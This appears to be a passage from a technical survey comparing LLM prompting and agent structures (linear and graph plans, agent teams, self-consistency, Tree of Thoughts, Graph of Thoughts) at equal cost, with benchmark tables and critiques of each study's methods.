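In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) came close to a direct test of ordering against splitting, in which a model would attempt the same problems once with a linear plan and once with a plan whose branches can run in parallel. They ran six methods on five benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, and repeated the runs five times.

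Direct prompting, chain of thought and plan-and-solve each use a single call. The other three methods use several. In ReAct, the model picks one subtask at a time, after seeing the result of the last one. In plan-and-execute, it writes a complete list of subtasks and then carries them out in order, one call each. In a graph version of plan-and-execute, the model also starts with a complete plan, but it marks which earlier subtasks each subtask depends on, so independent subtasks could run in parallel.

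None of the six is Tree of Thoughts, Graph of Thoughts or Branch-Solve-Merge. The largest study of agent teams, discussed below, doesn't test those three together either. Shin and Kim's sorting experiments included the first two.

### Linear and graph plans compared

The benchmarks included 617 competition problems from the hardest level of MATH, short programming tasks (HumanEval), and questions requiring facts from several Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA). In the creative writing task, the model had to write a story that included the answers to five or ten trivia questions.

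| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Linear plan | Graph plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5 | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 90.8 ± 0.4 |
| MATH | 50.1 | 52.1 ± 0.4 | 48.0 ± 0.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 82.5 ± 0.6 | 84.3 ± 0.3 |
| Writing, 5 questions | 49.6 | 62.5 ± 0.5 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Writing, 10 questions | 51.3 | 54.3 ± 0.6 | 63.9 ± 0.6 |
| HotpotQA | 63.2 | 63.0 ± 0.6 | 65.2 ± 0.5 |

The linear plan did better on math and the graph plan did better on everything else. All six gaps are larger than the two spreads added together. But the spreads only measure how much the score changes when the model answers the same questions again, at a setting that keeps its replies as repeatable as possible, and not how much it would change with different test questions. The gap on MATH is about 25 problems out of 617, and the one on HumanEval is two or three problems.

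The most reliable result is for stories with ten trivia questions, where the graph plan got about 96 more answers out of 1,000 into the stories than the linear plan did. The graph plan's higher overall average (69.4 against 67.8) depends on this result. Without it, both plans average 70.5.

### Why did the linear plan cost more?

The linear plan used more tokens than the graph plan on every benchmark. Plan-and-solve, which usually uses the most tokens of the single-call methods, is included for comparison.

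| Benchmark | Calls, linear | Calls, graph | Tokens, plan-and-solve | Tokens, linear | Tokens, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1 | 4.1 | 468 | 2,443 | 1,943 |
| MATH | 6.3 | 4.1 | 974 | 10,521 | 4,330 |
| HumanEval | 6.0 | 4.1 | 767 | 7,887 | 3,857 |
| Writing, 5 questions | 6.8 | 4.2 | 740 | 8,630 | 3,432 |
| Writing, 10 questions | 8.4 | 4.0 | 948 | 18,784 | 6,596 |
| HotpotQA | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1,584 | 8,255 | 6,600 |

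The graph plan usually cost four to five times as much as plan-and-solve. The linear plan cost almost 12 times as much on stories with five questions and almost 20 times as much on stories with ten. Each call repeats the question and the earlier results, so the cost rises quickly as a plan gets longer.

On math problems, neither plan was worth the tokens it used. Chain of thought beat both on GSM8K while using fewer than 400 tokens per problem. On MATH, the linear plan scored two points higher than chain of thought but used 12 times as many tokens.

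### Did the shape of the plan make the difference?

Liu and colleagues suggest that linear plans suit math and reasoning because these tasks require strict logic, while graphs suit writing and reading comprehension because they require divergent thinking. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results above.

The prompts in their appendix point to a simpler explanation. The linear prompt requires a list of subtasks, with the instruction "repeat as needed". The graph prompt requires a structured data format and includes a template with exactly three subtasks, in which the second depends on the first and the third depends on both. GPT-4o mini seems to have copied this template most of the time. The graph version averaged 4.0 to 4.2 calls on every benchmark, whether the problem was a sum or a story with ten trivia answers, which is consistent with one call for the plan and three for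 the subtasks. The linear plans had between four and seven subtasks.

The template is a chain, since no two of its subtasks can run at the same time. The printed example of a graph plan, for a story about Harry Potter, is also a chain: list the questions, find the answers, write the story. The experiment may therefore have compared short chains with longer ones. A test of structure would use the same subtasks in both versions and change only which results each call receives.

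The length of the plan could also explain the large gap on stories with ten questions. The score counts the correct answers in the story and doesn't measure how well it reads. A printed linear plan for a similar story has the model identify the questions, research them, outline, draft and revise, and the model can drop an answer each time it rewrites the story.

Liu and colleagues checked their explanation on 50 new questions from MT-Bench, ten in each of five categories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers from 0 to 10.

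| Category | Chain of thought | Linear plan | Graph plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 8.22 | 8.05 | 8.53 |
| Roleplay | 7.74 | 7.46 | 8.29 |
| Reasoning | 8.11 | 7.08 | 7.46 |
| Math | 9.14 | 8.52 | 8.49 |
| Coding | 6.76 | 5.11 | 4.87 |

The graph plan ranked first in writing and roleplay, as expected. It also beat the linear plan in reasoning, where the linear plan did worse than every method except direct prompting. The two were practically tied in math. With ten questions per category, small differences mean little. A single chain of thought beat both plans on logical tasks, the only consistent result there, which is an argument against separate calls rather than for a linear plan.

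### A better planner or a better executor?

One model can write the plan while another carries out the subtasks. Liu and colleagues tested the graph version on MATH with all nine pairings of three Qwen2.5 models, which had 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose much more with a larger executing model than with a larger planning model. Models trained to reason at length also executed subtasks better at every size.

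This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the right decomposition made almost every failed GSM8K problem solvable. But in least-to-most prompting the subproblems guide the whole solution, whereas here most plans probably had the same three-part outline. The executing model also receives the original question with every subtask, so a strong model can make up for a poor plan.

### Choosing a method for each question

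Liu and colleagues then built a rule for choosing among the six methods, which works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and considers whether it calls for logic, repeated attempts or divergent thinking. It then picks a method from a list with descriptions.
2. The program runs that method.
3. The model rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. The program accepts the answer if the rating is at least 0.7.
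4. Otherwise, the program moves through three groups, trying direct prompting, then a single-call method, then a multi-call method. It picks at random within each group and makes at most three attempts in total.

The table compares the rule with the best fixed method on each benchmark. (The scores differ slightly from the five-run averages above.)

| Benchmark | Best fixed method | Score | Tokens | Score with the rule | Tokens with the rule |
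|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Chain of thought | 93.2 | 396 | 93.6 | 517 |
| MATH | Linear plan | 52.1 | 10,521 | 52.4 | 2,560 |
| HumanEval | ReAct | 90.1 | 3,422 | 88.6 | 846 |
| Writing, 5 questions | Graph plan | 64.6 | 3,432 | 59.2 | 2,903 |
| Writing, 10 questions | Graph plan | 64.1 | 6,596 | 55.7 | 1,462 |
| HotpotQA | Graph plan | 65.5 | 6,600 | 65.3 | 1,640 |

On MATH and HotpotQA, the rule matched the best method with about a quarter of the compute, but the reported compute looks too low. Every question needs at least three calls (one to choose, one to solve and one to check), yet the reported average on HotpotQA is 1.14. That count evidently covers only the solving calls, and the token figures probably do too. On a short GSM8K problem, choosing and checking could easily use more tokens than solving.

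The rule did worst on stories, where it often stopped at a method that uses little compute. Its check is also unreliable. In one printed example, a story had to mention the highway in the title of a Bob Dylan album, Highway 61. The model wrote Route 66 and then, as evaluator, praised how smoothly the story included it. It rejected the story, but for its forced transitions.

The model picked the graph plan more often for writing and reading, but its prompt already included the claim that graphs suit "divergent tasks", so its choices don't support the theory about logical and divergent tasks.

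### Ordered and independent subtasks on the same budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for the amount of reasoning, one of the factors that Liu and colleagues had not controlled. They used questions that require several facts in a row, from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks. In the ordered version, a planner lists steps and each worker receives the results of earlier ones. In the independent version, the planner lists roughly independent subtasks, and the workers solve them in parallel. Both versions divide the same maximum number of thinking tokens among their workers, and a final call combines the results. The table shows average accuracy across four models and both benchmarks.

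| Thinking tokens allowed | One call | Ordered steps | Independent subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% |

The ordered version led only with small budgets, although order should matter a great deal for multi-step questions. At 10,000 tokens, the independent version was ahead even on MuSiQue's four-step questions, averaging 33.0% against 30.9%. A single call did better than both, at 36.4%.

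Passing results from worker to worker may cancel out the benefit of working in order. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single call got 124 MuSiQue questions right that the ordered version got wrong. In 23 of them, the workers had found the right answer but lost it before the end. Only the ordered version got another 72 questions right, often because it had considered more possibilities.

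Searching for information gives a cleaner comparison, because a program can run the same number of searches one at a time or several at once. *CHART* (2026) describes two copies of a model trained on the same data with the same reward and a budget of about 25 searches per question. One copy made a single search per turn, and the other made about four. The parallel searcher scored four points higher on 150 questions, a difference of only six questions. The sequential searcher took 4.4 times as many turns and read 2.5 times as many tokens, because it reread its growing record at every turn.

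### Do teams of agents follow the same pattern?

An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind, a coordinator divides the work among three agents and combines their findings.

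| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Team with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across websites | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |

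Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change in performance from a single agent was close to zero (−0.3%). But every kind of team beat the single agent on Finance Agent, by 57% to 81% in relative terms, and every kind did worse on PlanCraft, by 39% to 70%.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. In a financial question, one agent can read company filings while another looks for news about regulation. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts it. A team of agents split this into three jobs, including an inventory check that was pointless because every agent could already see the inventory.

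The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. On Finance Agent, three agents that never communicated still gained 57% when a final step simply joined their results together. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from doing more research. Kim and colleagues say they matched the teams' budgets to the single agent's, but coordinated teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

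Kim and colleagues' score for task complexity doesn't separate the two cases either. Finance Agent gets 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419, even though the scores were set partly according to how well the teams had done. The single agent was also much weaker on Finance Agent than on PlanCraft, so teams had more room to improve on it. This is the basis of the study's other rule, that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. Terminal-Bench is an exception, since the single agent scored only 34.4% and the coordinated team still did worse.

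The workers' quality seems to matter more than the planner's. When Kim and colleagues mixed a strong and a weak model from the same company in a coordinated team, the team scored two to five points higher on BrowseComp-Plus with the strong model as the worker than as the planner. These gaps are small for 100 tasks, but the teams did better with the strong worker for all three companies.

### Later tests of agent teams

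Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service, with a fixed limit on the tokens that all agents in a team could write. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and subject area. It lost by 13 and 22 points in the two combinations where the rule clearly predicted a gain. The study didn't test task structure. The team was also handicapped because its planner couldn't see the descriptions of the tools that another agent had to use, and that agent carried out only about a quarter of the planner's orders for changes exactly as written.

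*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why structure might matter. If all agents start with the same information and receive nothing new from outside, their messages can't add any. Messages can add information only if the agents hold different evidence, as when each has read a different filing. The proof doesn't limit the gains from more computation, so a team with identical information can still do better by working on the problem for longer.

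The better structure for the same tasks can depend on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) covers programs that come with a proof of correctness. With Gemini 3, splitting the proof into subgoals worked much better than using one sequential agent, but with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models it worked worse.

Results for parallel work may also be harder to reproduce. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), agent teams worked on two coding tasks in two sessions with the same model. On the task that the agents could divide up freely, 13 of 27 results differed significantly between sessions, while none did on the task whose steps form a chain. A single run on a freely divisible task is therefore weak evidence for or against an agent team.

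Large teams can still help on big projects with a deadline. *Agensh* (2026) reports on five demanding software tasks, each with a six-hour limit. One agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, and 128 agents passed 28.8%. The comparison holds time equal but not tokens, so it shows what a user can gain by paying for more agents, not that a team makes better use of the same budget.

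## Do the gains last at equal cost and with newer models?

A method that makes 20 calls often beats a single chain of thought, but the gain may come from the extra calls rather than from how the method arranges them. Suppose one chain solves 70% of a set of problems and a 20-call method solves 80%. If a majority vote over 20 chains also solves 80%, the arrangement has not improved accuracy. An equal-budget comparison tests for this by giving every method the same amount of compute.

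*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods at equal cost. Self-consistency, which takes a simple vote over independent reasoning chains, usually matched or beat the more elaborate methods. The main exception was Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4.

### Calls, tokens and dollars

A budget can count calls, tokens or dollars. If a method reads n_I tokens and writes n_O tokens, then

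total tokens = n_I + n_O

cost = α₁ · n_I + α₂ · n_O

where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's prices for reading and writing. When a program samples several replies to the same prompt, it pays for the prompt only once.

The three measures can disagree. The invented example below uses GPT-4's prices from 2023.

| | 20 chains from one prompt | 20 ratings of long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 20 | 20 |
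| Tokens read | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Tokens written | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Total tokens | 5,000 | 41,000 |
| Cost | $0.27 | $1.26 |

The two columns show the same number of calls. The ratings use eight times as many tokens but cost about five times as much, because input tokens cost less than output tokens.

To show that counting calls can mislead, Wang and colleagues built a method in which each call produces four solutions, so 15 calls produce 60. It did better than self-consistency at the same number of calls, but never at the same number of tokens. They therefore prefer to count tokens, although a token count leaves out waiting time.

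### Seven methods on the same budget

Wang and colleagues allowed up to about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. They used 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, HotpotQA, a set of commonsense questions, and TheoremQA, whose college-level problems require theorems.

Besides self-consistency, plan-and-solve and least-to-most prompting, they tested three methods in which later calls build on earlier answers. In multi-agent debate, six copies of a model answer the question, read one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. In Reflexion, the model criticizes a failed attempt before trying again. In progressive-hint prompting, the prompt includes the model's earlier answers as hints. They tested the seventh method, Tree of Thoughts, only on the Game of 24.

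Self-consistency beat debate and Reflexion on four of the five datasets and matched them on HotpotQA. It also beat the other three methods in most cases, although plan-and-solve combined with voting did better on HotpotQA. The comparisons with debate and Reflexion gave similar results for GPT-3.5 and three open models.

Debate gained little after its first round. The answers became more alike from one round to the next, so the later rounds added few new ideas. Each round also took more compute because every copy had to read what the others had written. Independent chains don't influence one another and keep producing different answers.

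More votes don't help on every question, however. When a model's most common answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. With two possible answers, voting raises a model's average score mainly when the model is right more than half the time on most questions.

### Tree of Thoughts against 100 chains

Wang and colleagues repeated the original Game of 24 experiment on the same 100 puzzles. The table shows how often each method's selected answer was right, and how often at least one of its answers was right.

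| Method | Selected answer right | Any answer right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tree keeping 5 states | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4, tree keeping 3 states | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4, tree keeping 1 state | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-4, 100 chains | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5, tree keeping 5 states | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5, 100 chains | 4% | 46% |

With GPT-4, the tree outperformed the chains by either standard. The chains stopped improving early, so a larger budget would not have closed the gap. Keeping three states worked as well as keeping five, which suggests that the original tree was wider than necessary.

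Whether a tree or self-consistency is better for GPT-3.5 depends on whether the user has a program to check the answers. With such a program, one correct answer among the 100 is enough, and by that measure self-consistency's chains led the tree by 46% to 35%. When self-consistency had to pick one answer by vote, the tree led by 25% to 4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that simpler methods are better for weaker models, because GPT-3.5's tree did considerably worse than self-consistency, but their figures support this only in the first case.

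### Should the money go to proposing or evaluating?

Wang and colleagues also split the tree's budget between proposing equations and evaluating them. They then changed the evaluator but kept GPT-4 as the proposer.

When the program discarded states at random instead of using ratings, it found at least one correct answer for only 4% of the puzzles, so the tree needs an evaluator. But a cheaper evaluator worked nearly as well. With GPT-4 as both generator and evaluator, 100 puzzles cost $159.87 and the tree found a correct answer to 76 of them. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, the cost fell to $33.53 and the tree still solved 72. Rating each state once instead of three times lowered the share of selected answers that were correct by only one point.

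Using the cheaper model for proposals worked much less well. With GPT-3.5 proposing and GPT-4 evaluating, the tree found a correct answer to only 38 puzzles. In the original paper's model swaps, too, a weaker proposer lowered performance far more than a weaker evaluator.

### How well does a model check its own answers?

Checking a finished answer to a harder question is more difficult than rating a state in the Game of 24. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge its own answers on the five datasets with a yes or no. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often GPT-4's judgments would have been right if it had accepted every answer.

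| Dataset | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All verdicts correct | If it accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 15.6% | 93.7% | 93% |
| Commonsense | 98.7% | 6.0% | 90.1% | 91% |
| HotpotQA | 99.4% | 2.9% | 67.5% | 67% |
| MATH | 91.1% | 46.1% | 70.7% | 55% |
| TheoremQA | 94.5% | 23.2% | 54.7% | 44% |

GPT-4 accepted nearly every answer it judged. Its verdicts on GSM8K were 93.7% accurate, but most of the answers were right to begin with, and it caught fewer than one in six of the wrong ones. Its verdicts clearly added information only on MATH. On TheoremQA, GPT-4 was right slightly less often than if it had rejected every answer, which would have been right about 56% of the time.

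Changing the form of the question didn't solve the problem. On MATH, a plain yes or no worked better than a score from 1 to 10 (61.3% correct) or a probability (53.7%). In a separate test on 160 answers, half of them right, having GPT-4 reason before giving its verdict raised its accuracy by only one answer, from 78.75% to 79.375%.

Weighting each answer's vote by how often GPT-4 accepted it improved results on GSM8K and MATH but worsened them on the other three datasets. Reflexion beat self-consistency by a wide margin when it had a perfect check, but fell behind when it relied on GPT-4's own check.

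### Trying again until the answer is right

If a reliable checker is available, a program can skip the search and have the model start over after every wrong answer. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (Potamitis and Arora, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The program tries every problem once, then retries the unsolved ones until it has solved them all or used up the budget. The model receives no feedback about what went wrong.

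In one comparison, direct prompting, chain of thought, Tree of Thoughts and Reflexion had the same budget in dollars. With GPT-4o mini, chain of thought solved 94% of the original 100 Game of 24 puzzles and beat Tree of Thoughts. Tree of Thoughts needed fewer attempts to reach a given score, but each attempt cost much more. At a higher temperature, which makes replies more varied, chain of thought solved every puzzle with half the budget.

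Retrying saves money because the program stops as soon as it succeeds. If each chain has an independent 10% chance of solving a puzzle, the program needs ten chains on average. Self-consistency with 100 chains would cost the price of all 100 and probably still choose a wrong answer. But retrying can't help with puzzles that the model never solves, and such puzzles limited GPT-4's 100 chains in 2023.

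Retrying depends on having a way to check each answer. In the Game of 24, a program can test whether an equation equals 24 without knowing the solution. For HumanEval's programming tasks, it can run tests if someone has written them. HotpotQA has no such check, so the program compared each answer with the hidden correct one and retried if they differed. A user who had the correct answer wouldn't need the model. On a yes-or-no question, learning that the first answer is wrong also reveals the right one. Potamitis and Arora acknowledge that their method doesn't apply to tasks without a direct check, so the HotpotQA results show only how often at least one attempt succeeds.

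With Llama 3.3 70B, however, Tree of Thoughts did slightly better than chain of thought on HotpotQA. On HumanEval, the simpler methods stopped improving early, and Potamitis and Arora expect Tree of Thoughts and Reflexion to overtake them with a larger budget.

### Re-tests by the designers of rival methods

Several later papers compare a new method with Tree of Thoughts, and their results for Tree of Thoughts vary widely. Researchers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the baseline.

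*Chain or tree?* (Tang and Wu, 2025) proposes a "matrix of thought", in which the model builds each column of ideas one at a time, using the previous idea to avoid repetition, and summarizes the column before starting the next. With GPT-4o mini on 100 randomly chosen Game of 24 puzzles, chain of thought solved 28%, the tree 36% and the matrix 66%. The matrix also had access to retrieved documents. Without them it solved 52%, though it is unclear why documents would help with a puzzle that requires only arithmetic.

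They also compared the methods on three sets of 500 factual questions. Tree of Thoughts got 0.5 to 1 percentage point more answers exactly right than the better chain-of-thought prompt, and scored within a point of direct prompting. This fits the original finding that search can't supply a missing fact. The comparison doesn't equalize costs, and the published running times don't include plain Tree of Thoughts.

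*MDToC* (2025), which introduces another tree-like method, reports a much larger advantage for Tree of Thoughts with the same model. The table lists these results with the earlier ones and those from a study of a small trained model, discussed below.

| Test | Model | Chain of thought | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 4% | 74% |
| *MDToC* | GPT-4 Turbo | 4% | 74% |
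| *MDToC* | GPT-4o | 9% | 88% |
| *MDToC* | GPT-4o mini | 3% | 56% |
| Tang and Wu | GPT-4o mini | 28% | 36% |
| Small trained model | Llama 3 8B | 17% | 32% |

With GPT-4o mini, Tree of Thoughts leads chain of thought by 53 points in one test and 8 in the other, so the choice of puzzles and prompts can matter more than the method. Results differ even for GPT-4. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a test in which Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4 solved only 41% of 100 random puzzles.

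The last row of the table comes from *TSLM*, by Kim, Doo and Seo (2026). They trained Llama 3 8B to write several possible next steps together and mark each as open, a dead end or a solution. A program then has the model continue the open branches. For comparison, they trained one copy on correct solutions only and ran Tree of Thoughts with it. They trained another to write out a whole search, including wrong turns, as one long chain. They used the Game of 24 and a task of finding the shortest path across a grid with walls and pits.

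| Task | Correct solutions only | Tree of Thoughts | Search as one chain | Kim and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids up to 10×10 | 78.2% | 95.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Grids up to 20×20 | 33.0% | 42.7% | 81.1% | 91.5% |
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% | 100% |
| GSM8K | 55.8% | 62.3% | 55.9% | 61.6% |

The test was generous to Tree of Thoughts, which succeeded if any of the first 100 endpoints in its search was right, while the other methods had one attempt. (The paper's text gives the tree 17% on the Game of 24, but in its results table that is the score of the model trained on correct solutions.)

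Accuracy with tree search fell from 95.0% to 42.7% on larger grids, which Kim and colleagues present as a failure of external search. But the model had trained only on grids up to 10×10, and its accuracy without the tree also fell by more than half. The tree can choose only among the moves this model proposes. Models trained on complete searches, including wrong turns, lost much less accuracy. Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same difference in small transformers they trained on bridge graphs.

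Training on searches also let a small model solve the Game of 24. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 1,200 solved games, and it failed all 100 test games. Kim and colleagues trained a model on 1,200 puzzles with complete search trees, and it reached 100%. It also recognized 97 of 100 unsolvable puzzles. However, they had to train it separately for each task, while Tree of Thoughts works with an existing model.

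### Graph of Thoughts and Branch-Solve-Merge

Wang and colleagues did not test Graph of Thoughts or Branch-Solve-Merge. *MDToC* reports that Graph of Thoughts solved two to seven percentage points more Game of 24 puzzles than Tree of Thoughts with each of four models. It does not report how much computation was used for these results, so the difference could be due to extra computation.

Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) measured both scores and costs in *ReasonBENCH*. They ran ten methods on six tasks with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, repeating each run 30 times. They later clarified the prompts and made the program accept more answer formats. The table shows average scores before and after these changes, with costs for the original prompts.

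| Method | Original prompts | Refined prompts | Cost compared with one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 10.6% | 31.3% | 0.4 times |
| Chain of thought | 27.6% | 39.8% | 1 |
| Self-consistency | 22.8% | 41.0% | 5 times |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 40.7% | 50.6% | 33 times |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | 12.7% | 17.7% | 8 times |
| Graph of Thoughts | 33.6% | 42.0% | 38 times |

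With the original prompts, Graph of Thoughts scored almost 11 points higher than self-consistency. With the refined prompts, it scored one point higher, well within the margin of error, and cost about seven times as much. Much of its apparent advantage had come from unclear instructions and answers rejected for their format, which hurt the simple methods most.

The breadth-first tree still led self-consistency by almost ten points, but it cost more than six times as much, so the two weren't compared on equal budgets. Giving self-consistency more votes might not have closed the gap, since two of the six tasks, programming and writing sonnets, don't suit voting.

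The ranking also varied between runs. On HotpotQA, the best method beat the runner-up in only 77% of paired runs, so a single run could reverse the order. Fleet of Agents, a search method designed by some of the same researchers, had the highest average score overall.

The closest thing to an equal-budget test of Branch-Solve-Merge is still the original comparison with self-consistency on writing questions, which matched the number of judgments but not the number of tokens.

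### What newer models do without a tree

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, so they can try an equation, reject it and go back within a single reply. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) gave such models 25 Game of 24 puzzles in one message. OpenAI's o1, tested around the start of 2025, solved 73% of a fairly easy set. In June 2025, Rahman and Mishra tested three newer models on the same set and a harder one, without allowing them to write code.

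| Model | Easier puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% |
| OpenAI o3 | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 32% |

The most common mistake was declaring a puzzle unsolvable, and a model that had done so once was more likely to do it again on later puzzles. Putting 25 puzzles in one message therefore probably lowered the scores. Rahman and Mishra concluded that these models still struggled with trial-and-error search.

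Newer results have superseded that conclusion, with the choice of model mattering far more than the choice of method. Potamitis and colleagues also gave 12 reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, the same 100 puzzles that Yao and colleagues used, with a direct prompt and no outside search. The models' average scores ranged from 0% to 95.9%, so the best of them did much better than GPT-4 with Tree of Thoughts in 2023. With GPT-4.1 Nano, none of the ten methods solved more than 21.3%.

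If a model already solves 95.9% of the puzzles, tree search can add only about four points. Retrying the unsolved puzzles would take fewer calls than tree search, adding only about 4% to the total, and would raise the score to 99.8% if failures were independent. In practice, the model may fail on the same few puzzles each time, and a different search might then help.

Repeated sampling still helps on harder problems, even when the model already reasons at length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that majority voting raised the model's accuracy on math problems from 79.8% to 86.7%. Voting over GPT-4o's shorter chains of reasoning did not close the gap to DeepSeek-R1, even with the same total number of tokens.

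Improving the evaluator can be a better use of a budget than having the model think for longer. Potamitis and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models wrote more tokens at each higher setting, but their scores did not reliably improve. When a perfect check replaced the usual ratings in three search methods on the Game of 24, all three scored higher and varied less from run to run.

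Search can also help with constrained writing, at least with small models. In the sonnet task, the model has to follow a fixed rhyme scheme and include three given words. With GPT-4.1 Nano, Fleet of Agents succeeded every time, while ReAct never did. DeepSeek-R1 also scored zero in ten direct runs, but such a strong model may have failed completely more because of output format or length limits than because of rhyme.

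*ReasonBENCH* does not include crosswords or list sorting among its six tasks. Results on the Game of 24 are a poor guide to results on either, because the game involves neither rare words nor long inputs.

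## Can a model choose the structure itself?

A user who writes a plan for Graph of Thoughts has to know how the task divides before the run starts and decide how many attempts to allow at each step. Finding good settings can cost far more than solving a problem. Tuning Tree of Thoughts for the Game of 24 would have cost Fricke and colleagues $1,224 and taken 27 days with one call at a time. Running calls in parallel and reusing stored results cut this to $154 and 13 hours. The tuned version solved 66% of the test puzzles, up from 63%.

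Only three of the 15 prompting methods they classify determine their structure automatically. Liu and colleagues' rule lets a model choose among ready-made methods, but the model could also work out each problem's dependencies itself.

### Can models tell which steps are independent?

*Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (Lin, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,600 everyday tasks similar to the pasta dinner example. The model receives the steps, how long each one takes, and which steps must come before others. It has to work out the shortest possible time to finish the task, assuming unlimited helpers.

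| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 13.0% | 19.9% | 3.9% |
| With worked examples that show the reasoning | 65.7% | 22.6% | 7.6% |
| With worked examples and the dependency graph | 73.0% | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| With worked examples, model writes the graph first | 77.7% | 35.5% | 6.9% |

GPT-4 was much better at finding dependencies than at calculating with them. When labeling which steps depend on which, it scored 89.8 on one set of tasks and 85.6 on another, while human annotators scored 89.3 on both. A short program can find the longest path through a dependency graph without error, so GPT-4's weakness at the calculation matters little if the model only identifies the dependencies and code does the scheduling.

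Later systems for agents use this division of labor. In *GAP* (2025), an agent draws up a graph of subtasks before it uses tools such as a search engine or a calculator, then runs independent subtasks in parallel. The system in *Atomic Task Graph* (2026) also recovers from failed steps by repairing only the affected part of the graph, instead of planning everything again.

### Building the graph during the run

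A complete graph drawn up in advance can still turn out to be wrong. In *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts*, the model builds the graph one layer at a time:

1. The model writes up to three thoughts that would help to answer the question.
2. A further call judges whether each thought is complex. If it isn't, the model answers it directly.
3. If a thought is complex, the procedure starts again with that thought as the question. The final answer of this nested graph becomes the answer to the thought.
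4. Once every thought has an answer, the model writes the next layer and chooses which earlier thoughts each new one draws on.
5. The run ends when the model marks a thought as final, or after three layers.

The experiments allowed one level of nesting. With up to nine thoughts in the main graph and nine more inside each, a single question could take more than 80 calls. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. "Self-guided dialogue" is an earlier method by the same team in which the model prompts itself repeatedly without branching.

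| Test | Direct prompting | Chain of thought | Self-guided dialogue | Adaptive graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, options shuffled | 37.4% | 38.6% | 39.4% | 49.5% |
| GPQA, original order | 54.6% | 49.0% | 48.0% | 55.1% |
| HotpotQA | 72% | 75% | 76% | 80% |
| Crosswords, correct words | 2.5% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Game of 24, 20 hardest puzzles | 10% | 20% | 25% | 50% |

The paper's headline 46.2% improvement on GPQA is a relative gain, from 39.4% to 57.6%, for GPT-4o on shuffled answer options. In the original order, the first option is always correct. GPT-4o mini tends to choose the first option anyway, so the graph raised its score by only half a point on the unshuffled questions.

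GPT-4o mini graded the HotpotQA answers by judging whether each meant the same as the correct one. Under exact matching, the graph did slightly worse than direct prompting (51% against 54%). In the crosswords, it had no advantage over the dialogue without branches, and the paper concedes that any sufficiently persistent method might do as well. The Game of 24 result is more promising, although it amounts to ten puzzles against five. None of these comparisons gives the simpler methods an equal budget.

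*ARIES* (Gimenes, Cao and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. A policy model reads a description of the graph so far and picks the next action, such as splitting a problem, solving a part, correcting a solution or merging results. A reasoning model then carries out that action. Because the policy model's choices vary, the program samples five and takes the most common.

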